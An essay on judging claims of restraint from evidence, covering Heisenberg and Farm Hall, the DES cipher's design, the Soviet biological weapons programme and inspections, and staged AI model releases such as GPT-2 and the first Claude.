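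This seems unlikely. Heisenberg had laughed at the idea of microphones a month earlier, and by late evening he knew that the Americans had a bomb, so there was little left to protect. He would also have been teaching Hahn something false by giving him the crude picture. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that Heisenberg understood more than he told Hahn. Gottstein, although he sides with Heisenberg, prefers the simpler explanation that Heisenberg had once made a rough estimate and no longer remembered it.

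A technical error like this is better evidence than a statement of motive because it is much harder to explain if the claim of ability is true. Suppose, hypothetically, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Heisenberg had worked out how a bomb functions before August 1945. Suppose also that a physicist who had worked this out would make the mistake 5% of the time, and one who hadn't would make it 50% of the time. The mistake then lowers the probability that Heisenberg had worked it out from 50% to about 9%.

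Weizsäcker's remark that the physicists had refused on principle is weak evidence that they did. A group that had refused might make such a remark 90% of the time, but a group that had failed might well make it 60% of the time, since both would prefer to look principled. The remark therefore raises the probability of a refusal from 50% to only 60%. A speaker can choose a motive that suits the occasion, whereas Heisenberg had nothing obvious to gain from getting the physics wrong in front of Hahn.

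The mistake does not fully settle whether Heisenberg held back. It shows that he had not mastered the theory of the bomb, but the lecture shows that he could work out most of it in about a week once he knew that a bomb was possible. Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, took the mistake as a sign that Heisenberg had not worked on bombs during the war. According to Gottstein, Bethe also thought that Heisenberg might not have wanted to know the answer. A physicist can hold back by declining to do a calculation, but he might also skip it for lack of interest, and the written record would be the same in both cases.

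### Papers from the war, a diary and some unsent letters

Documents written before Hiroshima could not have been shaped by it, so they are the best evidence of whether anyone decided to hold back at the time. They offer little support for the stronger form of the Lesart. In April 1939 the chemist Paul Harteck, who was also at Farm Hall, and his assistant wrote to the army about an explosive far more powerful than any other, which they said would give the first country to use it an "unsurpassable advantage". The physicist Amand Lucas, who quotes the letter in Europhysics News, adds that Weizsäcker told the army's weapons office in July 1940 how a reactor might produce a new nuclear explosive. Weizsäcker applied for a patent in 1941, and in February 1942 Heisenberg explained the idea to senior officials.

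Men who had refused on principle from the start would hardly have volunteered all this. They could have changed their minds later, but no document in the record shows that they did. In a letter to a friend in October 1941, Heisenberg called large-scale destruction by atomic energy a fantasy for the time being, which suggests that he doubted it was feasible. In a 1947 account of the project, he wrote that events had "spared" the physicists the decision whether to aim at a bomb, which would mean that they did not decide against one.

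Bagge wrote his diary just after Hiroshima, but he kept it private. In the original entry for 7 August he complained that some of Germany's "best physicists" had done nothing to help separate uranium-235. In 1957 he and Diebner published a version with edited entries about Hiroshima. These gave the impression that the Germans knew a bomb was possible but never seriously considered making one. The changes are good evidence that the two men wanted to improve the story, and they make Bagge's later testimony hard to trust. In 1994 he claimed that German physicists had never discussed building a bomb, although at Farm Hall he had described such a discussion.

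The unedited entry is mixed evidence on whether the physicists chose to hold back. Bagge had clearly wanted more work on uranium-235, so they were not united in refusing. But his complaint that eminent colleagues would not help is roughly what Powers would expect. Bagge did not record whether those colleagues lacked interest, resources or willingness.

The last evidence concerns a conversation in September 1941, when Heisenberg visited his old teacher Niels Bohr in German-occupied Copenhagen. The military use of fission came up while they were talking in private. Heisenberg later said he had wanted to ask whether physicists on all sides might agree not to build such weapons. Bohr broke off the conversation, and people have argued ever since about what Bohr had heard. Heisenberg told Gottstein that he had been deliberately vague because he could have been executed for revealing the German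 project.

After reading the Danish edition of Jungk's book in 1957, Bohr drafted several replies to Heisenberg but sent none of them. His family released them in 2002. In them, Bohr strongly rejected Heisenberg's account of the visit. Since he never published them, he was probably not trying to win over the public. But he wrote them at least sixteen years after the visit, in answer to a book that had annoyed him, and left them unfinished.

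Even a perfect record of the meeting would establish only what Heisenberg told Bohr. That might help historians judge whether he wanted to hold back in 1941, and perhaps why, but not whether Germany could have made a bomb. The release of Bohr's drafts changed few minds. Rose thought they exposed Heisenberg, Powers said they filled in one small episode, and Weizsäcker said Bohr's memory was wrong.

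### A late claim about a cipher

A claim of restraint can be well supported even when it is made late. In the early 1970s, IBM began developing a cipher to protect messages between cash machines and a bank's computer. The US government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had advised on the design. IBM and the government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in it.

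DES scrambles a block of 64 bits (ones and zeros) in sixteen rounds, using a secret key of 56 bits. In each round, eight small tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. An attacker could undo all the other steps with ordinary algebra, so the cipher's security depends on the numbers in these tables. Outsiders could read the numbers but did not know why the designers had chosen them.

In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking such ciphers. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way, gets both encrypted, and compares the results. Both messages are encrypted with the same key, so its effect cancels out when the attacker looks only at the difference between them. The S-boxes turn some differences into others more often than chance would. The attacker can work out the key by following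 the most likely pattern of differences through the rounds, over very many pairs.

The attack broke several other ciphers much more easily than DES. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1991) broke one version of a Japanese cipher called Feal with eight encrypted messages and a stronger version with fewer than 2,000. They needed fewer than 60 for an eight-round version of Lucifer, IBM's earlier cipher, but eight-round DES took 15,000, chosen from a pool of 50,000. Their first attack on the full sixteen-round DES took slightly more work than trying every key.

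Biham and Shamir also tested DES with altered S-boxes. Random S-boxes made the cipher very easy to break, and changing a single entry could weaken it. Reordering the original eight S-boxes could cut the work of attacking the full cipher from about 2⁵⁸ steps to 2⁴⁶, a factor of about 4,000. They concluded that the unpublished design rules had played a crucial role.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained these results four years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the designers had known of the method by 1974, called it the "T attack", and chosen the S-boxes to resist it. They had kept this secret after discussions with the NSA, because the method worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries.

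Coppersmith was an interested party, and his claim looks no better than Weizsäcker's on timing alone, since he spoke only after others had published the method. But he also listed the design rules, which anyone can check against the tables. One rule concerned a pattern in which three neighbouring S-boxes receive altered bits in every second round. The designers thought this pattern gave an attacker the best chance, so they arranged the tables to make its probability as low as they could, which was 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234, each time it occurs.

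Biham and Shamir had used this pattern in their attack on the full cipher. It has to succeed six times in the twelve rounds that matter, so it works about once in 234⁶ attempts, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴. They estimated that their improved version of the attack would need roughly that many chosen messages. Someone holding the secret key would have to encrypt those messages for the attacker, which makes the attack hopeless in practice. If the designers had left the chance of success at each step twice as high, the attacker would have needed only one sixty-fourth as many messages.

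Coppersmith had read Biham and Shamir's work and might have fitted his list of rules to the tables afterwards, but the tables are unlikely to have been strong by luck, since random tables fail badly and reordering the real ones can ruin them. A more plausible alternative is that the team made DES strong through good general workmanship, without knowing about differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith's discussion of linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack that he did not claim the team had known about, allows a partial check of this explanation. He wrote that a stricter rule would have protected DES better against the newer attack but that, as far as he remembered, the team had not used it. By his figures, the linear attack needed about a tenth as much text as the differential one, and the attacker did not have to choose the text. DES was therefore less well protected against the attack that he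 did not claim the team had foreseen.

The tables are therefore strong evidence that the designers had the knowledge, but they cannot show how much of it came from IBM and how much from the NSA. They also largely answer the second question, whether the designers held back at the time. If the designers knew the method in the 1970s and published nothing about it until 1994, they withheld it. The German physicists' failure to build a bomb does not support the same inference, because they may have been unable to build one.

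We still have only Coppersmith's word for the motive for the silence. National security is a plausible reason, but the S-boxes would be just as strong if IBM had kept quiet to protect a commercial secret. The public's suspicions of the NSA also had some basis. An encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library quotes an account in which the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes but pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. A shorter key makes it easier to try every possible key, so the agency seems to have wanted a cipher that resisted clever attacks but that a large enough computer could break.

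### What the cipher had and the physicists lacked

Coppersmith could support his claim with the S-boxes, which the government had published in 1977 and which neither he nor IBM could change in 1994. If the designers had known nothing of differential cryptanalysis, the S-boxes would very probably have been much weaker against it, and Biham and Shamir would have discovered that before Coppersmith made his claim.

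The Farm Hall scientists also had dated evidence, but all of it would look the same if they had never held back. The 1942 army report contains a reasonable estimate of the critical mass, which its authors could have made whether or not they wanted a bomb. Either a lack of heavy water or a lack of enthusiasm could explain the unfinished reactor, and the absence of a bomb doesn't show why nobody built one.

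This difference came partly from what each group did with its knowledge. The DES designers kept their method secret but used it in a public product, where others could find evidence of it. Someone who holds back completely leaves no such evidence unless they deliberately create it. If Heisenberg had written out the calculation from his lecture of 14 August 1945 four years earlier and left it sealed with a notary in a neutral country, historians would know that he had understood the bomb in 1941. A developer can now do much the same with a cryptographic commitment, a published fingerprint of a secret document that can later be used to prove the document existed in the same form when the fingerprint was published. But Heisenberg's sealed calculation would not have proved why he kept it from the army, even if he had enclosed a note giving his reasons.

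## Inspections, defectors and physical traces: the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Farm Hall physicists claimed to have held back from building a weapon that they probably could not have built. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was able to build the weapons it claimed not to have. From 1975 until the early 1990s, it said it had no biological weapons while secretly running the world's largest programme to develop them. Outsiders learned the truth from the pattern of deaths after an accident, from defectors and from visits to laboratories.

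### A ban without inspectors

The United States had given up these weapons first, in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced them unconditionally and promised to destroy the country's stocks. A British proposal for a treaty banning the weapons everywhere led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

As Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky explain in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (1991), the ban covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine but not a weapon. Anyone checking compliance has to find out both what work the laboratory is doing and why.

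The convention provided no inspectors to find this out. A government that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. Sweden and others wanted stronger provisions, but neither superpower asked for them. The Soviet Union preferred each country to check on the others by its own means. The United States had already decided it was better off without these weapons, whatever others did, and knew that negotiating inspections would be slow and difficult.

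The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided to expand its programme. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) dates the decision to 1971–72, when the country was preparing to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. The defence ministry ran its own secret laboratories and directed a second branch under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* puts Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000 at the height of the programme. Some of them did genuine pharmaceutical work, which made the cover more convincing.

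Every secret activity also had a "legend", a story that gave it a peaceful or defensive purpose. Zilinskas writes that a regional official who became curious about a Biopreparat institute would be told that it was doing defensive research and was secret for that reason. The story was believable because the Soviet Union did have a programme to defend itself against germ warfare. Most of the people working on the weapons did not know what their work was for either.

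In 1986 the Soviet ambassador told a conference on the Biological Weapons Convention that his country had no biological weapons and did no research to produce them. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) quotes this statement and reports that in 1987 the Soviet Union began submitting annual lists of laboratories under a new agreement. The first list included five defence ministry laboratories, one of them in Sverdlovsk. Outsiders now knew where some of the laboratories were, but they had been given a false account of the work done there.

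### The tainted meat of Sverdlovsk

Outsiders had been arguing about Sverdlovsk since 1980, when reports reached the Western press that many people there had died of anthrax in spring 1979. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it by eating infected meat, through the skin or by breathing in spores, but not normally from each other. Soviet journals reported that the victims had eaten or handled meat from diseased livestock. American agencies believed that the victims had inhaled spores from a military laboratory.

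Several facts supported the Soviet account. Anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. The authorities had also acted as though meat were the danger, putting up warning posters and burning uninspected meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south.

In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the outbreak presented this account in the United States. Their precise figures included 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin cases, with 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and three colleagues heard them and thought their case was plausible but needed more evidence from patients and autopsies. The account was plausible because so much of it was true. The physicians' hosts could not check the crucial claim about how the victims had caught the disease, and the KGB,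 the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records.

Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team pieced the record together without the hospital files. The Russian government had a list of 68 dead, compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. Pathologists still had notes on 42 autopsies, and the team could check names and dates against gravestones. The team also visited relatives and survivors to ask where each patient had been before falling ill.

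They knew where 66 patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. They placed 57 of the patients within a narrow strip, about 4 kilometres long, that ran from Compound 19, the military laboratory, to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients lived inside the strip.

Five men who neither lived nor normally worked in the area helped the team narrow down the date. They had attended classes for military reservists at an army base inside the strip. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so they probably caught the disease there during the day. The earliest illness the team could date began on 4 April.

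The researchers then checked wind readings from the city's airport, which they obtained from an archive in Colorado. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed such a wind. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, so the animals blamed for infecting the city were themselves downwind of the laboratory.

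People who lived elsewhere fell ill after spending their days in the strip, and the strip and the villages lined up with the wind on one particular Monday. Bad meat sold in one district could have produced a cluster of victims, but it would not explain either of these facts. Sceptics objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close by than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a drifting cloud widens as it thins, so it reaches more people.

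The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quoted Meselson as calling the result "definitive proof". The result proved that the anthrax had come through the air from Compound 19, but it did not establish what the compound was for. Officials there had told the Russian press that they were working on a better vaccine, and a vaccine laboratory can also have accidents. The study concluded that what the compound had been doing "remains to be learned". Outsiders needed people who had worked in the programme to tell them what the compound had been doing.

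### Pasechnik and the four institutes

In a 1963 estimate quoted by Leitenberg, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union was actively researching germ warfare, but they had too little evidence to say whether it was preparing to attack with it. They had found no weapons factory, but noted that ordinary vaccine plants could be used for production. From 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union every year of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but still lacked firm proof.

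Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad (now St Petersburg), supplied much of the missing evidence. In 1989 he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. His account persuaded the British and American governments that they had badly underestimated the programme. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised the programme with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that it existed. The public learned Pasechnik's name only in 1994, so for about five years hardly anyone outside a few governments could judge his evidence.

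Under this pressure, Gorbachev agreed to let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat institutes, which Pasechnik knew well. Frank Malinoski, a US Army medical researcher on the team, recalled in the Frontline interview *Frank Malinoski* that he flew to London in mid-December 1990, expecting to be in Moscow a day or two later. Soviet officials stalled for two weeks, and the visits did not begin until January. The long negotiations over terms had given the institutes time to clear things away and rehearse their stories. The team had about two days at each institute.

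The visitors walked through room after room stripped of equipment. Malinoski remembered an empty cold store two storeys high and about 40 feet square. When he and his colleagues asked what it had held, they got only vague answers. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials kept them out of some laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. International rules allowed only two laboratories in the world to hold the virus, and Koltsovo was not one of them.

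The hosts said that they were working on defences against biological weapons, and that if their equipment seemed large, this was simply how they did things. It was hard to prove them wrong from any one machine, because much of the equipment used to make weapons is dual-use, meaning that it is also used to make products such as vaccines and medicines. At Pasechnik's old institute, the staff said that suspicious equipment was for agricultural projects.

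Malinoski was not convinced, mainly because of the scale. The United States did its defensive research in two buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, while this part of the Soviet effort alone filled multi-storey buildings in four cities. Scale is only moderately good evidence, since the Soviet Union built many things larger than they needed to be. But people running a harmless programme would also have had little reason to empty its rooms. Some of the hosts also boasted in the corridors, away from the tape recorders, that they knew far more about these diseases than the Americans did.

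When the interviewer asked for proof that the work was not defensive, Malinoski first named the intelligence reports and the defector, Pasechnik. The visits therefore mainly tested Pasechnik's account. He had described particular institutes and what they did, and the visitors found matching buildings and evasive staff. Without his account, they would have known much less about what to ask for and which answers were false.

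One of the Soviet hosts later confirmed that the visitors had been right. Kanatjan Alibekov, the first deputy director of Biopreparat, had accompanied the team to all four institutes. Malinoski remembered that Alibekov answered questions when he had a safe answer and otherwise offered rhetoric. Alibekov defected to the United States in 1992 and shortened his name to Ken Alibek. He told the Americans that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors before and during the tour. He had held a higher post than Pasechnik and knew more about Biopreparat as a whole. His account was not fully independent, because by then he also knew what the West suspected, but he had taken part in the deception he described.

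### Yeltsin's admission and the closed laboratories

In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, referred in a speech to "a lag in implementing" the convention. The phrase understated some seventeen years of violations, but it was the first official admission of them. Meselson and colleagues cite a newspaper interview from later that year in which Yeltsin said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

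A confession usually deserves more weight than a denial because it is more damaging to the person who makes it. Yeltsin's was less damaging than most, since he could blame a state that no longer existed. He also had something to gain, because American law made aid for dismantling Russia's strategic weapons conditional on a commitment to comply with arms control treaties. These incentives might explain why he spoke when he did, but they are a poor explanation of the emptied rooms and the wind data from Sverdlovsk.

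Yeltsin banned the programme by decree in April 1992, but the decree did not show that the work had stopped. He put a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces, a general, in charge of enforcement. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to what became known as the trilateral process. Western teams could visit any non-military biological site in Russia, Russian teams could make return visits, and Russia would clarify its account of its past work.

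The process began with a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. British and American officials attended as observers, but in practice they asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on, and the observers left frustrated.

Western teams visited four sites, the most they were allowed, in October 1993 and January 1994. They had already seen one of them, Obolensk, in 1991, and at the other three they found signs of weapons-related work since 1975. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also suspected. Russia counted these organisations as separate sites, so the teams could visit them only by giving up a visit somewhere else.

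The inspectors never got into the military laboratories, which had been central to the programme. According to Leitenberg, Russia agreed in principle in May 1995 to open them, and the first visits were due that August but had still not taken place in May 1996. Negotiations had also stalled over Russian demands to inspect American facilities in other countries. The process ended that year, after the US secretary of state did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister.

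Part of the trouble was that the people with the most to hide were still in charge. NTI notes that many of the officers who had run the Soviet programme took control of Russia's biological defence work and of the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that under Vladimir Putin, senior officials withdrew Russia's earlier admission and again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive.

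### An American renunciation that Moscow doubted

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007), Soviet officials assumed that the United States had continued its biological weapons programme despite the ban. The American claim to have stopped was true, but the suspicion was natural because the Soviet Union was continuing its own programme and lying about it.

American intelligence may have encouraged it. During the 1960s US agencies used double agents to feed Moscow false information about germ weapons, and after Nixon's announcement they reportedly added that a secret American programme was continuing. Officials in Washington stopped the operation in 1971. The Soviet leadership papers now available do not mention the operation, so it may have had no effect, but if it did, the United States made its own restraint less credible.

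It is also unclear how many Soviet officials really believed in an American programme, since claiming to believe in one gave them an excuse for their own. Malinoski thought the authorities had probably convinced the institutes' ordinary workers that it existed, but he doubted that the officials who showed him around believed it, because secrets are hard to keep in the United States. Alibek maintained he had believed in it until he saw the American sites.

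He got the chance in December 1991, when a Soviet team made a return visit. The team chose four sites: Fort Detrick, a test ground in Utah, a former weapons factory in Arkansas and a vaccine maker in Pennsylvania. The visitors saw dilapidated storage bunkers, derelict production lines and partly dismantled test chambers. The Utah test ground still worked, but the Americans had used it for defensive research during the Gulf War.

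The Soviet side claimed afterwards that the United States had a mothballed programme it could restart. Alibek concluded that it did not. In another interview, Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, his reasons were that the sites had plainly been abandoned and that Soviet intelligence did not know of any others. His argument needs the second reason, because four abandoned sites do not rule out a working factory elsewhere. How much that reason proves depends on how good Soviet intelligence was, and Western intelligence had underestimated the very large Soviet programme for years.

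Alibek also said that a general had told his subordinates in the delegation that they would lose their jobs if they found no evidence of an American programme. If that is true, they would have reported the same thing whatever they saw, so their report isn't evidence either way.

Alibek told this story after he had settled in America, where people would welcome it. His actions at the time partly support it. He resigned from the army in January 1992, within weeks of the trip, and The Independent reports that he came to feel he had spent 17 years doing what he should not have done. But he might have resigned anyway, because the Soviet Union was falling apart at the same time and he came from Kazakhstan, which had just become independent.

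Historians can now check the American renunciation in a way that Soviet officials could not in 1969. Zilinskas notes that most of the documents explaining Nixon's decision are public, whereas the Soviet ones remain classified. The decision was partly self-interested, because a government review had found that germ weapons were of little military use to the United States, and officials feared that other countries could easily copy them. The restraint was real, but the country gave up less than it would have by renouncing a weapon it valued.

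The openness had its limits. In September 2001 the American press revealed three secret government projects, one of which was a mock germ factory. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but the government had left it out of its annual declarations under the convention. Soviet officials had defended their own institutes in much the same way ten years earlier. Outsiders had good reasons to trust the American government more than the Soviet one, but few of those reasons came from the projects themselves.

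### What the defectors could know

Pasechnik's testimony has held up well. The visits bore out what he had said about the institutes he knew, Alibek confirmed that the hosts had lied, and Yeltsin admitted the violation. Alibek's own testimony has a more mixed record, and most of his errors concern matters outside his experience.

Philip Russell, a retired general who advised the US government on smallpox, told the Los Angeles Times that he trusted Alibek's first-hand knowledge of Soviet anthrax production. He was less sure of Alibek's more alarming claims about genetically altered viruses, some of which turned out to be second-hand. Alibek replied that he had based those claims on Russian scientific articles. In 2003 he also said he had "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but nobody found any biological weapons there.

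NTI reports another of Alibek's disputed claims, that the Red Army used a disease against German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. Alibek was born years after the battle and reached this conclusion by studying its history as a medical student.

Alibek also made money from fear of germ warfare. By his own count, he and the organisations that hired him won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts, many for work on protecting against the diseases he warned about. This is a good reason to be careful with his later predictions, but it matters less for what he told intelligence officers in 1992, before he had built a business. Even then, as a defector, he depended on his hosts and had a motive to seem important.

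Honest defectors could report only what they had been able to learn. The Soviet system kept each ministry's secrets from the others, and Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the defence ministry had yet spoken truthfully about its part. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. Alibek said that the Sverdlovsk compound had made anthrax weapons, which would fill the gap left by the field study. But the compound belonged to the defence ministry, so an account from someone who had worked there would be stronger.

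As a result, outsiders know a lot about what Biopreparat's scientists did but little about how the generals planned to use the weapons. Defectors could show that the capability existed and that the denials were false, but not why the leadership wanted the weapons. Staff at AI companies may be in a similar position if they know their own project well but did not attend the meetings where the company decided what to do with it.

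### Why absence is harder to prove

Inspectors can show that a country has a weapons programme by finding one weapons factory, but to show that it has none, they would have to rule out every place where a factory might be.

Suppose a country has 40 suspicious sites, and an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that it is hiding a weapons programme at one of them, with each site equally likely. Inspectors who visit the right site always recognise the programme, which settles the question. If they visit four sites at random and find nothing, the probability of a programme falls only from 50% to about 47%, because four visits would miss an existing programme 90% of the time. They would have to find nothing at 36 sites to lower the probability to about 9%.

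This assumes that the inspectors choose where to go. If the host opens 36 sites and keeps four closed, it will put any secret programme in one of the closed ones. The inspectors will then find nothing at the 36 open sites whether or not the programme exists, so the probability stays at 50%. Western teams were in a similar position in Russia after 1992. They could learn about the civilian institutes they visited, but not about the military laboratories. An evaluator working inside an AI company faces the same problem if the company decides which models to show.

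The Russian case was harder still, because when equipment is dual-use, even a thorough search may leave inspectors unsure whether they are looking at a former weapons plant, a future one or an ordinary drug factory. Some of the plants the Western teams visited changed to other uses, but it was hard to tell whether the cause was disarmament or the collapse of the Russian economy.

The accused party can make verification easier by giving a full account of its past, which inspectors can compare with what they find. In 1994 the United States and Britain gave Russia confidential accounts of their old weapons programmes. Russia's presentation later that year fell well short of what the two countries had expected.

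Full access can also settle a narrower question, such as whether a particular site has done banned work. Russia suspected Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool, of making anthrax. The company had in fact packaged a vaccine for British troops before the Gulf War. When a Russian team visited in March 1994, Evans gave the team the access it asked for and showed that the company had never done any banned work. The visit could not rule out banned work elsewhere in Britain.

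Such openness carries risks even for the innocent. The American drug company Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and let Russian inspectors into two of its sites in February 1994 only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. The visits alarmed the rest of the American drug industry. The industry's hostility to inspections was one reason the United States rejected a draft agreement in 2001 to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention.

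## Staged releases and abilities left out: GPT-2, the first Claude and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers sometimes release AI models they once withheld, which lets outsiders examine them. OpenAI withheld and then released GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude in 2023 and said it had withheld an earlier version in 2022. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately left out some of the model's hacking ability.

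### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared uses such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, then released the larger versions over the next nine months.

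| Date in 2019 | Parameters (learned numbers) | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

This is the best-known example of a staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps. The steps can be based on model size, as here, or on user group or function. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the term only in May, when it revised its earlier decision to withhold the full model. In November OpenAI wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan". That is accurate if "original" means May, but the February announcement had not set out a series of steps.

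The February post does show that OpenAI decided at the time to hold back. OpenAI gave its reason on the day it revealed the model, before anyone could ask why the model was missing. When it released the half-size model in August, OpenAI said in *GPT-2* (2019) that it planned to release the full one in a few months, but that misuse of the half-size model or a worrying finding by its research partners could change this. Outsiders could then watch whether OpenAI kept to these conditions.

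The researchers who called this a publicity stunt had some support from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who questioned the fanfare around the announcement. He is unlikely to have objected to caution itself, because his own institute had just done much the same. In May, it and the University of Washington had presented a similar text generator called Grover and, according to OpenAI's timeline, did not release the large versions. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, also decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model of its own. These decisions show that others in the field found the worry reasonable, but they are weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives, since both groups acted after OpenAI had set the example.

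### What the replications established

A replication is an independent attempt to build the same thing from the published description. OpenAI had expected replications, writing in February that other researchers had the skill to reproduce its results. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so.

A replication needs testing too, because it can have as many parameters as the original and still be less capable. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 and would publish it. He changed his mind after discussing the risks with OpenAI and others, and his own tests then showed that his model was much weaker than the original.

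On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the half-size model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size version of GPT-2. It scored close to OpenAI's figures on most standard tests, and they estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger language model. Anyone could therefore download a comparable model at least ten weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

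The replications made it very likely that OpenAI had described its model truthfully, since it would be odd if two graduates had got such results from the published recipe and OpenAI had not. They also showed that people with modest means could reproduce the ability, so OpenAI's restraint could delay misuse by months at most. From November, outsiders could download the original model and repeat the tests in the February paper, so they no longer had to infer its abilities from copies.

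Like a passed test, a successful replication provides almost no evidence of the developer's motive for withholding a model. Gokaslan and Cohen could have replicated GPT-2 just as easily whether OpenAI had feared misuse or wanted publicity.

Outsiders also can't use replication to date an ability unless the original developer has already published a description of it. If OpenAI had said nothing in February and then claimed in September to have had such a model all year, the Brown graduates' model would have shown only that somebody could build one by August.

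### No strong evidence of misuse

When OpenAI released the full model, it summarised what it and its partners had learned. Synced (2019) listed the main findings, including that people found the model's text convincing, others could adapt the model for misuse, and its output was hard to detect. OpenAI also said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

This finding doesn't show whether the danger had been imaginary, as critics could argue, or the slow release had worked, as OpenAI's supporters could reply. Until November the public had only the smaller versions and other people's models, so OpenAI's report on misuse covered those models but not the one it had withheld.

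This kind of misuse is also hard to detect. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote 1% of the posts on a website. Out of 10,000 posts, the detector would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. A modest propaganda campaign could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

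A study by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University gives a better idea of how much risk the final release added. People rated the credibility of text from the different versions out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the half-size one 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so most of the gain came with the August release of the half-size version. This supports OpenAI's decision to release the full model in November, but it also suggests that the company was withholding very little by then.

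### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became very popular within days. Anthropic released a competing chatbot, Claude, on 14 March 2023. About a week earlier, in an essay on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. Anthropic said that it generally did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was releasing Claude now because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

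Evidence from the time supports parts of this. In April 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant. They described chat models with up to 52 billion parameters, included sample conversations, and explained how repeated rounds of human feedback had improved the models. They released the human ratings they had collected but not the models. The paper appeared more than seven months before ChatGPT, so Anthropic could not have written it to explain falling behind.

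The paper is good evidence that Anthropic had a working chat assistant in spring 2022, but weaker evidence that the company had something it could have sold. A research model that talks sensibly to paid raters may still be too slow, costly or unreliable for millions of users. Anthropic never published the weights of the 2022 version, so outsiders can't compare it with the first ChatGPT.

There is much less evidence for Anthropic's stated reason for waiting, which was worry about a race. The April paper presented research and did not announce that Anthropic was declining to launch a product. The company explained itself publicly in March 2023, when ChatGPT had become famous and Anthropic was about to enter the market late. A claim of restraint was especially convenient then, because it made a late start look like a sign of good character. Anthropic was also barely a year old in spring 2022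 and had no consumer business, so it might have waited several months even without worrying about a race.

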